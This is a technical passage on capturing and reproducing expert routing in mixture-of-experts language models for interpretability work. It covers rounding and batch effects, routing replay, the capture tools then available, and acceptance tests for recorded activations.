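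Small errors are common because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 twice, one at a time, gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Kernels usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes these errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, explain how results can depend on the batch. An inference engine processes many requests together, and requests join and leave the batch while it runs. The batch size can affect which kernel the software chooses, and different kernels add numbers in different orders. A prompt's route may therefore depend on what else the engine was processing.

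Quantisation usually causes larger errors than these. It can change a route even if the router's weights stay at full precision, because earlier quantised layers change the stream that the router reads. A label such as "4-bit" may not describe the whole model. In Inkling, for example, the shared experts always use bfloat16, even when the routed experts use a 4-bit format. A record should therefore give the precision of the attention layers, router, routed experts and shared experts separately.

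TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a small error can be greatly amplified if it changes which expert is chosen. In a test of Mixtral at half precision, the absolute logit error relative to the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The page recommends using higher precision and leaving the weights unprocessed. Processing can, for instance, fold the learned scales of a normalisation layer into the next matrix. This is mathematically equivalent but rounds differently, and it changes the vector that a hook captures as the router's input.

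Some implementations also give each expert a fixed capacity. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 62.5 per expert, a 25% margin allows 78 tokens per expert. If the router sends 100 tokens to one expert, 22 are dropped, meaning they don't get that expert's output. Whether a particular token is dropped depends on the other tokens in the batch. Dropping a token changes the computation but not the router's selection, so the record has to show which experts actually ran on each token. Bistras and Johnson allowed a 10% margin and made their code stop with an error if any token was dropped, which is a sensible rule for research.

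### How often routes differ

Ma and colleagues measured the effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with the inference engine SGLang, then passed the same text through Megatron, a training engine. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed between the two engines, and 94% of tokens had a different set of experts selected in at least one layer. On average, a token's selection differed in about six of the 48 layers.

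If each layer had an independent 10% chance of a change, more than 99% of tokens would be affected. The lower figure suggests that changes cluster on certain tokens. A decision presumably counts as different even if only one of the eight experts changed, so most of a typical token's computation still went through the same experts.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two engines' predictions was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. Tokens whose probability differed between the engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

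These numbers compare two different engines, so they don't show how often one engine's results differ between runs, but they still matter for interpretability. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of a capture tool for vLLM, researchers have commonly generated text with vLLM and then used Hugging Face's Transformers library to study the activations. If vLLM and Transformers differ as much as SGLang and Megatron, a researcher may study experts that weren't used to generate the text.

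### Recording and replaying routes

Ma and colleagues' solution, Rollout Routing Replay, saves the experts selected during generation and reuses them in the training engine. It recomputes the gate weights with a softmax over the training engine's own scores for those experts, so the weights can still change, as in Xu and colleagues' version of a frozen route. Interpretability researchers who want to fix the weights as well must record them separately.

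Replay reduced the divergence from 0.00154 to 0.00075. This removed almost 90% of the gap between the MoE and dense models, so most of the MoE model's extra divergence came from different expert selections. Replay can't remove ordinary rounding errors, which also occur in dense models.

Developers of reinforcement learning software have adopted the method because mismatched routes can make training unstable. If training uses different experts from generation, the update changes experts that didn't help produce the text. *Relax* (2026), the report on one such system, found that replay reduced the mismatch in log probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) found that replay made previously unstable high learning rates usable. Both support the conclusion that routing is a major source of the mismatch, though they measure the mismatch differently from Ma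 and colleagues.

The routes take up little space compared with activations, but they add up over long texts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, stores each ID as a four-byte integer and says that replaying the records adds little overhead but carrying them adds a lot. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the records take 1,536 bytes per token. One byte per ID would be enough for 128 experts and would reduce this to 384 bytes.

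Miles stores routes for one token fewer than the text contains, presumably because the model never has to process the last token it generates. Each route belongs to the token the model is reading, not the one it is about to predict, so shifting the records by one position would pair every token with its neighbour's experts.

The same text can also take different routes before and after a training update, which *PR2* (2026) calls router drift. Replaying the old route isolates changes inside the originally selected experts, but it hides any change in how the model selects experts. Anyone who compares routes before and after fine-tuning should run both versions on the same engine, because a difference of about 10% could otherwise come from the engines alone.

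### What current tools capture

No tool in this table captures every value on the list above.

| Tool | Version | Residual stream | Router | Separate expert outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 3.0 (April 2026) | Yes | Scores | No hook listed |
| vLLM route capture | 0.21.0 | No | Expert IDs | No |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.1.0 (May 2026 copy) | Yes | No | No |

TransformerLens is a widely used interpretability library. Earlier versions reimplemented every model, while version 3.0 wraps the original Hugging Face code and leaves its weights unprocessed by default (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). This removes one source of routing differences. The *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module* lists hooks for an MoE layer's input, output and router scores. Together with the weights, these are enough to recompute each expert's output.

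The shape of the router scores depends on the software version. Version 5 of Transformers uses a compact format for them, according to the commit log of *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the TransformerLens repository. If that format keeps only the selected experts' scores, researchers must recompute the others from the router's input. TransformerLens 3.0 launched without support for loading a model across several devices, which ruled out many large MoE models.

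vLLM's route capture returns the ID of every selected expert in every MoE layer, but no scores or gate weights. It reduced throughput by about 2% in the developers' tests. Several situations leave gaps in the record. If the engine reuses cached results for the start of a prompt, version 0.21.0 marks those positions with −1. If it interrupts a request and resumes it later, it returns no routes for that request. This version also rejects pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different devices.

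The details change quickly between versions. In version 0.14.0, vLLM's *routed experts capturer* silently skipped any layer whose number was too high for its buffer. The September 2026 code raises an error instead. It also ties each route to its place in the cache, so that cached positions can keep the routes from the original computation.

vLLM-Lens captures and edits the residual stream, and its developers have run it on models with up to a trillion parameters. Because vLLM mixes requests in one batch, the tool keeps track of which tokens belong to which request. In a test on the dense model OPT-30B, it was about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens and 20% slower than vLLM without capture. The developers note that they had optimised it on the cluster they used for the test. The package page for *vLLM-lens*, developed by Alan Cooney, says that adding other hooks requires editing the source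 code.

Combining vLLM-Lens with vLLM's route capture would provide the residual stream and expert IDs for large models, as long as both come from the same run. Researchers should check whether the two features work together and whether vLLM-Lens captures the stream before or after the MoE layer.

nnsight is a more flexible alternative. NNsight's *llms.md* describes a general tracing system for reading and changing a model's internal states. Flexible tracing doesn't by itself expose values inside a fused kernel, so access to separate experts is likely to depend on how the model's code runs them. The vLLM-Lens announcement says that nnsight's vLLM integration, at version 0.6.3, had recently gained tensor parallelism but lacked pipeline parallelism and worked with only one version of vLLM.

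Newer tools also build on vLLM. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released on 31 August 2026 with 34 standard points for reading and editing activations. The announcement mentions the residual stream and attention, but not routers or individual experts. DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* lists residual streams, attention projections and feed-forward activations among the values its tool captures. IBM's *vLLM Hook* covers hidden states, attention and steering. Before using any of these tools on an MoE model, researchers should test what each captured value contains.

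### Acceptance tests

The tests proposed here need only a few hundred tokens and can find errors before a large capture begins. The test that needs the least compute checks the expert IDs. Each token should have exactly k different IDs in each layer, all between 0 and N − 1. This check finds cached positions marked −1 and layers that the software never filled in, where every ID may be zero. Running two different texts and confirming that their records differ helps detect stale data.

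The next test rebuilds the layer's output from its parts:

ŷ = Σ g_i E_i(x) + shared output

Researchers should compare ŷ with the captured output y, using the relative error ‖y − ŷ‖ / ‖y‖. Rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, so the error should normally be below 1%. It can be larger when the experts' writes nearly cancel. An error of 10% or more on most tokens suggests a missing shared expert or scale factor, or gate weights from the wrong stage. In a model such as Gemma 4, the comparison should use the routed sum before the final normalisation.

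The software should record y directly rather than calculate it by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it. Massive activations make the subtraction unreliable. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a value of 744, and bfloat16 numbers of that size are 4 apart, so adding an update of 1 to that coordinate would leave it unchanged.

To check the saved expert IDs, researchers should take a sample of tokens, run the expert named by each ID on the saved input, and compare the result with the saved output. If an ID is wrong, the two vectors will usually be very different. Rebuilding the sum from saved outputs doesn't reveal wrong IDs, because the sum doesn't depend on them.

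Researchers can test whether routes are reproducible by processing a fixed text twice with the same engine and batch, then with a different batch size, and then with any other engine the project uses. The text has to be fixed because generated text can diverge after a single different token. vLLM's *routed experts e2e* example returns routes together with token IDs, so it is a convenient starting point.

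The results should include the share of router decisions that changed, the average number of experts that changed in each, and the share of tokens with any change. For each token whose route changed, researchers should also check the first layer where it changed and measure the gap between the k-th and next-highest router scores, after adding any selection bias. If rounding caused the changes, most of these gaps should be tiny. Large gaps suggest a different problem, such as different weights or misaligned tokens.

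These figures also provide a baseline for interventions. If repeating a run changes 2% of router decisions and adding a steering vector changes 3%, most of the changes seen with steering may come from run-to-run variation.

The last test is an intervention that should change nothing, such as adding a vector of zeros, replacing an activation with itself, or replaying a run's own route. Researchers should compare a run without hooks, a run with hooks but no edit, and a run with the empty edit. If adding hooks changes the results, the hooks affect the computation, perhaps because they make the engine use different kernels. If adding the empty edit then changes the results by more than repeated runs vary, that suggests a bug in the editing code.

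The comparison should use logits and routes, because small changes can leave task accuracy the same. vLLM's developers found the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without route capture, which is reassuring, but some routes could have changed without affecting any final answers.

A hook that never runs also passes the empty test, so researchers should then make a large edit and confirm that the output changes. If the engine batches requests, they should also edit just one of two requests in the same batch and confirm that the other's output varies no more than it normally does between runs.
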